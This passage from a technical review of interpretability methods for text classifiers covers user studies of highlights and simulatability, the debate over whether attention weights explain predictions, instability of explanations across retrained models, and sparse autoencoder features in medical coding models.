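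Context also mattered. In the guessing task on abstracts, random n-grams scored 0.29, slightly above the 0.26 for single words chosen by relevance propagation or DeepLIFT. This comparison favours n-grams, since three of them can contain up to twelve words. Still, users of these two methods should probably show the surrounding words, as Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni recommend.

More recent tools let the reader decide how much text belongs together. *CafGa* (Boyle, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) presents an interface in which people group the words before the software calculates their influence. Participants found the resulting explanations more useful than those from two automatic methods, though people can misjudge how useful an explanation is.

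Highlights can also save time. In *HoT* (2025), language models marked the facts from the question that they used in their answers, and people checked the answers about 15 seconds faster with the marks visible. The paper also cites an earlier finding that poor highlights make people less accurate. The models write these marks as part of their output, so the marks' usefulness doesn't depend on tracing internal units.

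### Predicting the classifier on another text

A reader who understands one prediction may still not know what the classifier will do with the next text. Researchers call a model *simulatable* if people can predict its output on new inputs. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) describes mixed results from earlier studies of whether explanations help people do this. One study found that highlighted image regions didn't help people predict the output of a system that answers questions about pictures. Another found attention-based explanations useful, but its participants predicted the output from the explanation alone, much as in the guessing job.

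*Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) describes a stricter test with trained undergraduates. In one version, participants studied 16 examples with the model's predictions and then predicted its output on new examples. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations added and repeated their predictions on the new ones. In the other version, participants saw an input, the model's prediction and an edited copy of the input. They predicted the model's output for the copy, first without an explanation of the original prediction and then with one.

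In this design, the explanation always belongs to a different input, so it doesn't give away the answer. Correct and incorrect predictions were equally common, so participants couldn't succeed by guessing the true label. The prediction stayed the same for half of the edited copies.

The study collected 2,166 responses in 39 tests, using short film reviews and census records of people with high or low incomes. On the reviews, participants were right 62.7% of the time without explanations. LIME raised this by 0.99 percentage points (p = 0.834). Combining four kinds of explanation gave the largest gain, 3.8 points, which was also not significant. On the census records, LIME raised accuracy from 70.7% by 11.25 points (p = 0.014).

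The study gives good reason not to assume that explanations are useful, but it was too small to rule out a benefit for text. The 95% confidence interval for LIME on reviews runs from about −8.6 to +10.6 points, which includes both a sizeable loss and a sizeable gain.

Participants also rated how well each explanation showed the reason for a prediction. LIME had the highest average rating on the reviews, 4.78 out of 7, despite its tiny gain in accuracy. Higher ratings did not reliably go with better predictions. On text, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy between −2.9 and +5.2 points.

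### Why a deciding span may not decide the next text

One of the failures in this study involved the sentence "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events", which the model classified as positive. The model classified the edited copy, "A teary film, simple in form but vibrant with devoid events", as negative. Only 7 of 13 participants predicted the negative classification after seeing an explanation.

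Anchor, a method that looks for words that nearly guarantee a prediction, had returned only "bittersweet". From this, a reader can expect the same prediction when "bittersweet" is present but can't tell what happens when it's removed, because the word may be sufficient for the prediction without being necessary. LIME had listed five words, including all three that changed, but each had a weight below 0.04, so the reader had no reason to expect that changing those three would reverse the prediction.

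A span can also contribute the same amount to the scores of two texts that the classifier labels differently. Suppose a linear classifier has one unit that contributes 1.2 when a text contains "very good" and another that contributes −1.5 when it contains "dull". "Very good cast" scores 1.2, a 0.77 probability of being positive, and the explanation correctly highlights "very good". "Very good cast, dull plot" scores −0.3, a probability of 0.43, so the classifier labels it negative. Readers can't learn about the effect of "dull" from the first explanation, because the word doesn't occur in that text and its unit was inactive.

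With a hidden layer, even a span's own effect can change, as it did for "good" with and without "not". Other positive words can make a span unimportant, as happened to "complex" in the long whisky review.

A highlighted span also shows only one example of what activates a pattern, so the reader has to guess what else the pattern matches. SoPa marked "hippies" as the most negative phrase in a favourable review, but the highlight doesn't show whether "hippie" or "aging rockers" would have the same effect.

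This may partly explain why LIME helped with census records but not clearly with reviews. Every census record has the same fields, such as education and working hours, so a reader who learns that education mattered in one record can check it in the next. Two film reviews may share hardly any informative words. A list of a filter's top spans from many texts, like the groups Jacovi and colleagues proposed, gives the reader more to generalise from than one highlighted span does.

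### The same question for language models

Researchers have recently repeated this kind of test on language models, usually with another language model in place of the human reader. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked three models questions about Wikipedia passages. GPT-5-mini then guessed each model's answer to a second question about the same passage. Naming the word that had most influenced the first answer changed the share of exactly correct guesses by −1.1 to +0.6 percentage points. Quoting the most influential sentence raised it by 9.9 to 16.9 points.

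The sentences may have helped for a reason unrelated to the model's reasoning. The prompts gave the predictor both questions and the first answer but not the passage, so a quoted sentence could supply facts for the second answer. For one model, the most influential sentence raised accuracy by 16.9 points, while a random sentence raised it by about 4.5. The choice of sentence therefore mattered, but this doesn't show whether the predictor learned about the model or about the passage. With DeepSeek-R1 as the predictor, the gain for the same model was only 3.9 points.

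Unlike highlights, explanations written by models can state a general rule. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested such explanations with 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, such as two patients who differed in one or two features. Reading a model's explanation for one case raised the accuracy of predictions about the other by 3.8 to 10.8 points. This is the best evidence here that an explanation of one case can help predict another, though the cases came mostly from tables with fixed fields, the kind of data on which LIME had also helped.

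Rules can mislead as well. For about 5 to 15% of the explanations, depending on the model, all five predictors guessed wrong after reading them. GPT-5.2 chose to let a car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women, and justified this by a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women swapped places, it chose to swerve. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) gives a simpler, hypothetical case. If a model answers that dolphins swim because all aquatic animals swim, a reader will expect it to say the same of starfish, but the model may not.

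Written explanations seem to raise people's confidence more than their accuracy. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions. When participants saw its explanations of related answers, their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4% and their confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Some participants changed a correct prediction because of a persuasive but irrelevant detail. For example, after reading an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, one participant assumed the model would call police work dangerous.

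A list of active internal units hasn't helped either, at least in the largest recent test. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for unexpected behaviour in language models and edited the prompts to find its causes. In one case, Gemma 3 misstated the range of a programming function in 26 of 30 responses. After the researchers renamed the parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in 1 of 30.

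They then asked Claude Opus 4.8 to predict whether such edits would change Gemma's behaviour, with or without descriptions of Gemma's 15 most active sparse features at chosen positions in the text. The score is the probability that Claude ranks an edit that changes the behaviour above one that doesn't. Across 1,294 edits, adding the descriptions changed the score by between −0.005 and +0.004, depending on the settings, which is no improvement. Two other tools that read activations didn't help either.

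This test ranked features by activation, and a list of signed contributions might do better. But it would only partly solve a problem reported by Karvonen and colleagues: the tools' outputs usually described both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but hardly ever identified one as the cause of the other. Outputs from a tool that describes activations in sentences included an explicit causal statement for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered.

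A more direct option for readers who can run the classifier is to edit the text and see whether the label changes. The highlighted spans can suggest what to edit first.

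## Attention heads, retrained models and rival explanations

Most current text classifiers are transformers, networks that repeatedly mix information between the positions of a text through units called *attention heads*. A convolutional filter takes its maximum from one span, but a head averages over the whole text, using attention weights that determine how much information each position takes from every other. Tracing a classification through heads therefore requires choosing how to interpret these weights as well as which heads to examine.

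BERT, a transformer that researchers often use for classification, has 12 layers with 12 heads each. It puts a special token at the start of every text and computes the label from the final vector at that position. A trace usually starts from this *classification position*. It selects or combines heads and layers, then lists the words that receive the largest attention weights from that position.

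### Which heads to read

The choice of heads can change the explanation completely. Suppose a classifier has one layer with two heads, and the text is "a charming but dull film". The table shows the attention weights from the classification position.

| Word | Head 1 | Head 2 | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a" | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| "charming" | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.275 | 0.50 |
| "but" | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.055 | 0.08 |
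| "dull" | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| "film" | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The mean puts "film" first, the maximum puts "charming" first, and head 2 alone puts "dull" first. All three summarise the same weights correctly, but the weights don't show which word mattered most for the label.

Mylonas, Mollas and Tsoumakas (2022), in *An Attention Matrix for Every Decision*, try many such summaries on each text and keep the best one. They average the heads, multiply them or use a single one, and do the same with the layers. This leaves one table of weights between all pairs of positions. A word's importance is then the weight from the classification position to the word, the weight in the opposite direction, or the word's average or highest weight from all positions. For BERT, the number of combinations is:

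(2 + 12) × (2 + 12) × 4 = 784

To compare them, the method replaces each word in turn with a marker for an unknown word and records how much the probability of the predicted class falls. Each combination gets a faithfulness score:

score = average over all words of (fall in probability / rank of the word)

Dividing by the rank favors combinations that put the most influential words first. The table shows results for BERT on hateful posts and film reviews. Agreement measures how well the ranking matches the words annotators marked, where 1 is a perfect match.

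| Method | Faithfulness, posts | Faithfulness, reviews | Agreement, posts | Agreement, reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.180 | 0.011 | 0.296 | 0.139 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.487 | 0.062 | 0.391 | 0.169 |
| Mean of all heads and layers | 0.455 | 0.132 | 0.366 | 0.176 |
| One combination for all texts | 0.465 | 0.137 | 0.374 | 0.183 |
| Best combination for each text | 0.528 | 0.242 | 0.369 | 0.188 |

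Searching separately for each text has a built-in advantage on faithfulness, because it picks the best of 784 candidates by the same score the table reports. On agreement with annotators, which is a separate check, the search barely improved on the plain mean for these two datasets. It helped more on pairs of sentences, where agreement rose from 0.411 to 0.500. But across the five datasets with marked words, using one combination for all texts had a better average rank than searching for each text.

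A simpler alternative is to rank the words by the effect of replacing each one. The search has to measure these effects anyway, and the ranking would get the highest possible faithfulness score. No combination of attention weights can do better, so it's hard to see what the weights add.

No single head was reliably the best. Mylonas and colleagues counted how often each choice agreed best with the annotators. The mean of all heads did so 27% of the time, and each single head did so between 5 and 10% of the time. A fixed rule such as "always read head 6" would therefore miss the best choice on most texts.

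Texts with several labels cause a further problem, because BERT computes one set of attention weights for the whole text, whereas CAML has a separate set for each medical code. Mylonas and colleagues can still give each label its own explanation by choosing a different way to combine BERT's weights for each one. On abstracts about cancer, this raised the faithfulness score from 0.349 to 0.417.

### Different weights with the same prediction

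All these methods assume that attention weights can explain a prediction. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) tested this assumption on simpler classifiers with a single attention layer. In these classifiers, a recurrent network processes the text in both directions and produces a vector hₜ at each position. As in CAML, the score is the sum of αₜ(β·hₜ) over all positions, plus the bias b.

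They first compared the attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance, the gradient and the effect of leaving the word out. They used Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings order every pair of words the same way, 0 if the rankings are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. On long film reviews, the average τ was 0.37 with the gradient, which means the rankings agreed on about two thirds of the pairs, and about 0.30 with leaving words out. On newsgroup posts about baseball and hockey, τ was only about 0.1.

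Low agreement doesn't show which ranking is wrong. Most words in a text hardly matter, so their order is largely noise. The same noise affects the gradient and leave-one-out rankings, yet they usually agreed much better with each other than with attention. When Jain and Wallace used a network that processes each word separately, without a recurrent step, the τ between attention and the gradient rose to about 0.65 on both datasets. This suggests that the recurrent step causes much of the disagreement.

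Next, they kept the vectors fixed and changed only the attention weights. In one test, they shuffled the weights 100 times per text and recorded the median change in the prediction. In another, they searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the output probability by at most 0.01. They measured the difference with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical weights and about 0.69 for weights on entirely different positions. For many texts, they found weights whose divergence from the originals was close to that maximum.

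In one negative review, which calls the film "a waste of time", the classifier put most of its attention on "waste". The search found weights that emphasised "was" instead, and the probability of a positive label stayed at 0.01. Randomly shuffling the attention weights typically changed that probability by only 0.006.

The formula for the score shows how this can happen. If β·hₜ has the same value s at every position, the score is s + b whatever the attention weights are, because the weights always add up to 1. A recurrent network can make the values equal by passing evidence from "waste" along to the vectors at other words. Even when the values differ, the search can adjust hundreds of weights in a long review while keeping just one score the same.

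The main exception was a classifier that looked for diabetes in hospital discharge summaries. When it predicted diabetes, shuffling the attention weights changed the prediction a lot. Jain and Wallace think this is because a few words, when present, are strong evidence for the diagnosis, so attention to those words matters more.

### Removing the most attended parts

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) ran a more direct test by setting selected attention weights to zero, rescaling the rest to sum to 1, and recomputing the label. This tests whether attention identifies the vectors that matter to the last part of the network, an easier task than identifying the words that matter to the whole network.

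Their main classifier combines words into sentence vectors, then averages those vectors using attention weights. On questions from Yahoo Answers, removing the most attended sentence changed the predicted topic about 9% of the time, compared with 2% for a random sentence, so the weights contain some information about which sentences affect the prediction. But on each of the four datasets, at least 84% of the texts kept their label whichever of the two sentences was removed. One reason is that several sentences can provide the same evidence, like the backup units discussed earlier.

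To account for backups, Serrano and Smith removed vectors in ranked order until the label changed. A good ranking should need few removals. They compared ranking by attention weight with ranking by the gradient of the winning class's probability with respect to that weight. In every model that mixed information between words or sentences, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals than the attention ranking at least 1.6 times as often as it needed more. Multiplying the gradient by the attention weight, much like the correction suggested for CAML's rule, often did slightly better than the gradient alone.

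The results also clearly depended on how much the network had mixed the words beforehand. With a recurrent network, Serrano and Smith often had to remove a large share of the vectors before the label changed. They needed to remove far fewer with a convolutional network, which combined each word with at most two neighbours on either side. With no mixing at all, attention did about as well as the gradient or better. However, in the versions that applied attention directly to words, removing the recurrent step lowered accuracy from 75.5% to 72.3% on Yahoo Answers and from 56.6% to 50.2% on Amazon reviews.

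### Weights that a trained model would produce

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) object to how Jain and Wallace found their alternative attention weights. The search treated every text separately and left the rest of the network unchanged, so it didn't show that any trained model would produce those weights. They also argue that attention can be *an* explanation without being the only one.

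"Attention is not not Explanation" first tested whether the classifiers needed attention by fixing all the attention weights to be equal. F1 fell only from 0.964 to 0.960 on news articles, but from 0.775 to 0.706 on the diabetes dataset. The paper set aside the news and newsgroup datasets because we can learn little about attention by changing weights that a classifier doesn't need. It also trained eight models from different random starting weights. Attention barely varied between them on short film reviews, but it varied a lot on summaries for patients without diabetes, so large differences there are less surprising.

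Next, they trained a complete second model, the *adversary*, to imitate the original predictions with different attention. Its training minimised this quantity:

loss = difference in predictions − λ × difference in attention

A larger λ puts more emphasis on changing the attention. On long film reviews, one adversary had an F1 of 0.905, compared with 0.902 for the original model, while its attention differed by 0.615 out of a possible 0.69. On diabetes, a similar difference of 0.646 lowered F1 to 0.690. The alternatives were usually less extreme than those from the separate searches, but on the film reviews a trained model could reach very different attention weights with almost no loss in F1.

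Their strongest evidence for attention comes from another test. They trained a simple network that processes each word without its neighbours, then averages the results using attention weights from elsewhere. The table shows its F1 scores.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short film reviews | Long film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
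| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original recurrent model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The simple network did better with the original model's weights than with weights it learned itself, so the original weights do pick out informative words. The adversary's weights mostly made it worse. This is good evidence that ordinary training doesn't produce arbitrary attention. It is weaker evidence that attention explains a prediction, because a model can predict well with weights that are useless as a guide to words. On film reviews, the adversary was almost as accurate as the original, so accuracy alone wouldn't reveal which kind of model someone had.

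Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that whether attention explains a prediction depends on what "explanation" means. If a plausible reason is enough, the existence of other weights is no objection. If the explanation has to be faithful, with attention giving the one true account of the prediction, the adversarial models they trained are a reason for caution. A plausible reason may be enough for a shop that wants to help customers skim reviews, but a hospital that wants to find out why its software assigned a wrong code needs a faithful explanation.

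Later work narrowed the dispute but did not settle it. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that the same training method did not produce different attention on question answering or on judging whether one sentence follows from another. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) argues that forcing the adversary to copy the original model's mistakes limits the attention patterns it can find. It adds that very different attention may be an equally valid explanation, for example when it falls on another sentence that supports the same label.

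Attention does better when the goal is to communicate the label. In *The Explanation Game*, Treviso and Martins (2020) passed a few selected words to a simple model that had to recover the classifier's prediction. Words chosen by attention generally worked better than words chosen by gradients or deletion. As in the guessing task with human readers, success doesn't show that the words caused the prediction.

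Treviso and Martins also tested *sparse attention*, which can give a word a weight of exactly zero. Accuracy on long film reviews barely changed, falling from 91.8% to 91.5%. The vector at a position with zero weight adds nothing to the average, but the word there may still have had an influence, because the recurrent network could already have copied its information to a neighbouring position.

### What the weights multiply

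Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, worked out mathematically how attention differs from other explanations. They studied a classifier with one layer of K heads and a linear output. Its score is:

score = (1/K) × sum over heads i and positions t of αₜ⁽ⁱ⁾(W⁽ⁱ⁾·vₜ⁽ⁱ⁾)

Here vₜ⁽ⁱ⁾ is the *value vector*, the information that head i takes from position t, and W⁽ⁱ⁾ holds the output weights for that head. The product W·v is how much this information changes the class score per unit of attention.

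In "a charming but dull film", suppose W·v is 2 for "charming", −2 for "dull", 0.1 for "film" and 0 for the other words, in both heads. The contributions are then 0.55, −0.50 and 0.04, and the score is 0.09, so the classifier narrowly labels the text positive. "Film" has the highest mean attention but contributes almost nothing, and the attention weights don't show that "dull" counts against the label.

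For this kind of classifier, LIME comes close to recovering the contributions. Lopardo and colleagues proved that, for long texts in which no word repeats, its score for a word is approximately:

LIME score ≈ (3/2K) × sum over heads of W·(αv − α′v′)

Here α′ and v′ are the attention weight and value vector of the unknown-word marker that LIME substitutes for the word. LIME therefore measures how much more the word contributes than the marker would. The gradient also includes the output weights, and it has a second term for how changing the word would shift attention between positions.

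In the paper's example, every method marks "questionable" as important, but only LIME and gradient times input show that it counts against a positive label. Only the mean and the maximum of the attention weights rank "popular" first. The proofs cover only a single layer without further nonlinear steps, so the exact formulas don't apply to BERT. The basic objection still applies, because a deep network also transforms the information that a head collects before it computes a label.

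Nearly the same attention weights can accompany opposite outcomes. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) describes a language model that was told not to use a particular word. In the cases where the model was most likely to use the word anyway, the forbidden word received an average attention weight of 0.011 when the model used it and 0.012 when the model avoided it. The words "Do not" received 0.006 both times. These averages can hide differences between individual heads, but they show that knowing where information came from isn't enough to tell what the model did with it.

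### Words that have already mixed

Multiplying attention by W·v gives the contribution of a position, which is not necessarily the contribution of the word there. In BERT's first layer, the vector at "film" represents that word and its position in the text. Each layer then adds information from other positions. By the last layer, a large attention weight on "film" may mainly pass on information about "charming" or "dull".

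The vector at the classification position changes in the same way. It has already collected information in the first 11 layers, so the last layer's attention weights show only what that layer adds. A word that determined the label in an earlier layer may receive almost no attention in the last one.

How serious this is depends on how much each layer mixes. *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (2021) measures the size of what a position receives from elsewhere (c) and the size of what it keeps (k):

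mixing ratio = c / (c + k)

In the models tested, this ratio was well below 0.5, so each attention layer mostly preserved the information already at each position. Mixing between positions still adds up across layers. If each of 12 layers took 20% from other positions, only about 7% of the final vector (0.8¹²) would have stayed in place throughout. Real layers don't combine information this simply, but the calculation shows why a modest ratio isn't enough to make the last step of the trace reliable.

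*On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019) reports that information from different words mixes heavily, but that a vector can usually still be matched to its original word, though less reliably in later layers. The vector at "film" may therefore keep enough of that word to identify it while also holding the evidence from other words that decides the label. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) measures the mixing by setting one word's value vector to zero and checking how much the vectors at other positions change. This helps show where information went, but tracing it back to the input requires going through every layer.

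### Models that agree on the label but not on the words

Even explanations that don't use attention weights can differ between two nearly identical classifiers. In *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021) trained pairs of models on the same data with the same settings. Both models in a pair started from the same pre-trained transformer, such as BERT, and differed only in the random starting weights of the layers added for classification. The two models gave the same label to 88 to 98% of the texts, depending on the dataset and the transformer.

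For texts on which the two models agreed, the researchers compared the top quarter of the words in each explanation:

overlap = words in both lists / words in either list

Both models predicted a positive label for one film review. The first model's list was "substance", "rather", "at", "yarn", "coloring" and "movie", and the second's was "heart", "suspense", "at", "yarn" and the two pieces of "deftly". The lists share two of ten distinct entries. Only the second would lead a reader to think the praise in "deftly" mattered.

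Zafar and colleagues also compared each trained model with an untrained one that had the same transformer but random classification layers. The table shows the average overlap across four datasets and four transformers. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over slightly altered inputs, and SHAP estimates Shapley values by removing sets of words.

| Method | Two trained models | Trained and untrained |
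|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 68% | 69% |
| SmoothGrad | 67% | 64% |
| Integrated gradients | 56% | 50% |
| SHAP | 65% | 29% |

Trained models do disagree, but less than it appears from these figures. Two lists of equal length with an overlap of 65% share about 79% of their words. Two random lists would have an overlap of about 14%.

The second column is more worrying because the gradient methods picked nearly the same words whether or not the model had learned the task. Many of their highlights therefore probably reflect the pre-trained transformer. This may be partly because these versions used the size of the gradient and ignored its sign. SHAP's word choices differed much more between models that had learned the task and models that hadn't.

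Two models may give different explanations because they use different words to reach the same label, especially if a review contains several words of praise, so the difference doesn't have to mean that the method failed. Models that agree on most test texts may also still react differently to an edited text, and deletion-based methods measure that reaction. Zafar and colleagues mention repeated evidence as a possible cause of differing explanations but don't separate it from errors in the methods. Either way, retraining a classifier can change the reason a reader is given for a decision without changing the decision.

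An explanation can also be stable without containing anything about the task. The researchers tried both retraining the transformer's last two layers and leaving the transformer unchanged, so some models in this study may use an unchanged transformer. Its attention weights would then be identical in the two trained models and the untrained one, and an explanation based on attention would look perfectly stable.

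### Learning how to combine the heads

Recent methods learn from examples how to combine attention weights. *Learning to Explain* (Mihaila, 2026) uses 24 numbers for each word, two from each of the 12 heads in BERT's last layer. These are the attention weight from the classification position to the word and the weight in the opposite direction. A small network with 16 hidden neurons turns the 24 numbers into an importance score. The network learns from words that people or another language model marked as reasons for a label.

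To check whether this works on new tasks, Mihaila trained the network on two tasks and tested it on a third. The table shows F1 for agreement with human annotators.

| Method | Film reviews | Ungrammatical sentences | Hateful or offensive posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 0.258 | 0.387 | 0.293 |
| Mean attention in the last layer | 0.327 | 0.353 | 0.362 |
| Best other method | 0.350 | 0.356 | 0.396 |
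| Learned combination | 0.398 | 0.468 | 0.473 |

The learned combination came first on all three tasks. On the ungrammatical sentences, random words beat every method except the learned one, whose 95% confidence interval runs from 0.389 to 0.547. Some of its advantage comes from choosing how many words to highlight, while the other methods had to select a fixed number per dataset. On a measure that depends only on the ranking, some gradient methods did slightly better than the learned combination on two of the three tasks.

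These scores measure plausibility. The 24 numbers include neither the predicted class nor the value vectors, and the training examples show what annotators considered important. Mihaila also trained only on correctly classified texts. If a classifier labelled a review negative because of "hippies", this training would not teach the network to highlight that word. The network might still highlight it if the attention pattern resembled one that usually marks an important word.

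*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) learns to combine the weights of different attention heads to predict how the model's output changes when parts of the input are removed, which is a better training target for faithful explanations. It matches the quality of earlier methods with much less computation. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) applies the same idea to a model that reasons about images. It uses one attention value for every head in every layer, so a model with 32 layers of 36 heads has 1,152 values for each pair of an image region and a piece of generated text.

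Attention is easiest to defend as a low-compute way to predict the result of a removal test, although the learned combination can still be wrong about an unusual text.

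## Sparse features in place of mixed units

A trace is hard to understand if its units are hard to describe. The Yelp filter that responded to both "am so grateful" and "go wrong" was manageable because its spans fell into two groups that a reader could look through. The numbers in a transformer's token vectors are harder to describe. Many of them are high for unrelated words, so a reader learns little from knowing that one contributed 1.2 to the score.

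The usual explanation for mixed units is *superposition*. A network has to represent more concepts than it has units, so it stores each concept as a combination of units, and each unit takes part in many combinations. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network meant to separate these concepts by rewriting a token's vector as a much longer list of activations, nearly all of them zero. If this works, each nonzero entry stands for one recognisable concept, such as head injuries from falls, and the trace can name that concept instead of a mixed unit.

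### How the rewriting works

An autoencoder with m features turns the vector x of one token into activations f₁ to fₘ, then tries to rebuild x from them:

fᵢ = max(0, eᵢ·(x − c) + bᵢ)

x̂ = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

The vector eᵢ and the number bᵢ determine when feature i is active, and the vector dᵢ is what the feature adds to the reconstruction x̂. The vector c is the same for every token. Training adjusts all of them to minimise this quantity, averaged over many tokens:

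loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The first part of the training loss is the squared distance between the original vector and the reconstruction. The second part penalizes activations, so the autoencoder learns to rebuild each vector from only a few features. Some versions drop the second part and keep only the k largest activations.

Suppose the classifier applies a linear output layer to x, with output weights β and bias b. Its score then splits exactly:

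β·x + b = f₁(β·d₁) + … + fₘ(β·dₘ) + β·c + b + β·(x − x̂)

The product β·dᵢ acts as an output weight, so feature i contributes fᵢ(β·dᵢ). The last term comes from the reconstruction error and is not part of any feature's contribution.

Training doesn't label the features. Because there are thousands of them, researchers usually have a language model look at the tokens on which each feature is most active and write a label. The trace can now also fail because rewriting the activations as features lost something that mattered, or because a label doesn't describe its feature accurately.

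### From diagnosis codes to features to words

Wu, Wu and Sun (2024), in *DILA*, built sparse features into a medical coding model. Their starting point was PLM-ICD, which computes its attention weights for each code through a nonlinear step that is hard to take apart. DILA replaces that step with a matrix that holds one number for every pair of a feature and a code. For a given code, the matching score of token n is:

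mₙ = f₁ₙA₁ + f₂ₙA₂ + … + fₘₙAₘ

Here fᵢₙ is the activation of feature i at token n, and Aᵢ is the matrix entry that links feature i to the code. As in CAML, the matching scores become attention weights for averaging the token vectors. A decision layer then turns the average into the probability of the code.

To trace a code, we can rank the features by fᵢₙAᵢ, their share of the matching scores, and then show the tokens on which the top features are active. The matrix also summarizes the links between features and codes across all documents. For diabetes codes, the strongest links include those to features for low blood sugar, obesity and abnormalities of the pancreas.

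One feature in the paper covers falls and subdural haematomas, a kind of bleeding around the brain. Its activation is 10.4 on "subdural", 10.2 on "fell", and 9.2 on "from" in "fell from standing". The feature is active on "from" because that position has picked up information from its neighbours, so a highlighted token isn't always the word that made the feature active.

Wu and colleagues initialized the matrix from the official code descriptions by averaging the features of the words in each description. Before training, DILA's attention therefore works much like the description matcher that did as well as CAML in the physician's evaluation. Training changes the values, but some of the sensible-looking links may come from the descriptions rather than from anything the model learned about patients.

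The bigger limitation is that the matrix only sets the attention weights. The model still averages the original dense vectors, and the decision layer never receives the sparse features. The trace can show why "subdural" got a large attention weight, but not whether the vector at that position raised or lowered the probability. CAML's rule also omitted this factor. If the decision layer is linear, the contribution formula above would supply it, apart from the reconstruction error.

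DILA's F1 was 54.9%, compared with 54.6% for a version of PLM-ICD that Wu and colleagues trained with the same settings. The sparse features may still have reduced accuracy, because DILA started from a transformer that had already learned medical coding, while the retrained PLM-ICD did not. The original PLM-ICD had also reached 59.6% with larger training batches.

### Spotting the odd one out

Wu and colleagues used an odd-one-out test to check whether the features have recognisable meanings. For each feature, they took four snippets that strongly activated it and added one random snippet that didn't. The judge had to find the random one, so guessing would succeed 20% of the time. Two medical experts judged 100 features of each kind, sparse and dense, and a medical language model judged all of them. The dense units come from the layer of PLM-ICD that DILA replaces.

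| Judge | Sparse features | Dense units | Five random snippets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| Expert 2 | 0.69 | 0.42 | 0.19 |
| Language model | 0.58 | 0.34 | 0.19 |

The language model found the odd one out for 3,524 of 6,088 sparse features and 263 of 768 dense units. These totals exaggerate the difference because there are eight times as many sparse features. They also include lucky guesses. If the language model guessed whenever it saw no common theme, it recognised a theme in about 2,900 sparse features (47%) and 140 dense units (18%). Sparse features still have a clear advantage, but the language model could not recognise a theme in about half of them.

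The same team found a much smaller advantage in a follow-up, *Beyond Label Attention* (Wu, Wu and Sun, 2024). Experts found the odd one out for 49% of the features from one kind of sparse autoencoder, 56% from another, and 45% of the ordinary numbers in the token vectors. With 100 examples per method, the gap between 49% and 45% could easily be chance. The follow-up used different autoencoders and showed each token with its surrounding words, so it's hard to say why the results differ.

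Experts also checked the language model's labels for some of the features that had passed the test. They accepted 83% and 92% of the labels for DILA's sparse features, and 79% and 82% of those for dense units. Many of the rejected labels were only imprecise, such as "knee amputation" for snippets about amputation above the knee. In a worse case, the language model labelled snippets containing the unexplained abbreviation "ig ris" as insulin injections.

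### Removing features from the coding models

Wu and colleagues then tested DILA by removing parts of its matrix. For each document, they zeroed the links between the most probable code and the active features. That code's probability fell by 0.954 on average, and the other codes' probabilities did not change. Deleting the most attended tokens lowered the probability by 0.953 but also changed the other codes' probabilities by a total of 21.7.

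The zero follows from the design of the matrix, which they call an extremely precise explanation because of this result. Each code has its own column, so changing one column can't affect another code. The large drop is also expected. Once all the links to active features are zero, every token gets the same matching score and the attention spreads evenly over the document. The drop shows that the model needs focused attention to predict the code, but showing that the features at the top of the list mattered more than the others would require removing the top few and comparing the result with removing as many random ones.

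The matrix made faulty links easy to see. It linked the code for athlete's foot to a feature for ovarian cancer, and the code for injecting a platelet inhibitor, a drug against blood clots, to a feature for disorders such as Down's syndrome. Removing the wrong links for the injection code barely improved the model, reducing false positives for that code from 164 to 158 but increasing false negatives from 66 to 68.

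The follow-up left the coding model unchanged and trained the autoencoder on its token vectors afterwards. This reverses the order of the usual trace. Attention first selects the words, and the autoencoder then lists the features active at each one. These features can help when the selected word makes no sense as an explanation. In one example, the model highlighted "and" for an infected surgical wound. The highlight was less arbitrary than it looked, because the vector at "and" contained a feature for wounds that fail to heal.

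To test this on a larger scale, Wu and colleagues collected 12,891 cases in which attention had highlighted a word like "and" or "the". They had already linked each feature to the ten codes whose probabilities fell most when they subtracted the feature from token vectors. In 91% of the cases, the features active on the word were linked to the code for which attention had highlighted it. The figure was 37% when they used random directions instead of features, and 61% when they used the ordinary numbers in the vectors. This is the best evidence in the two papers that sparse features add something to attention.

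The removal tests were less encouraging. Removing the active features of the highlighted tokens lowered the probability of the top code by 0.837 and changed the probabilities of other codes by a total of 2.57. Deleting the tokens themselves gave almost the same figures, 0.834 and 2.64, probably because a token's active features make up nearly all of its vector, so removing them is much like removing the token.

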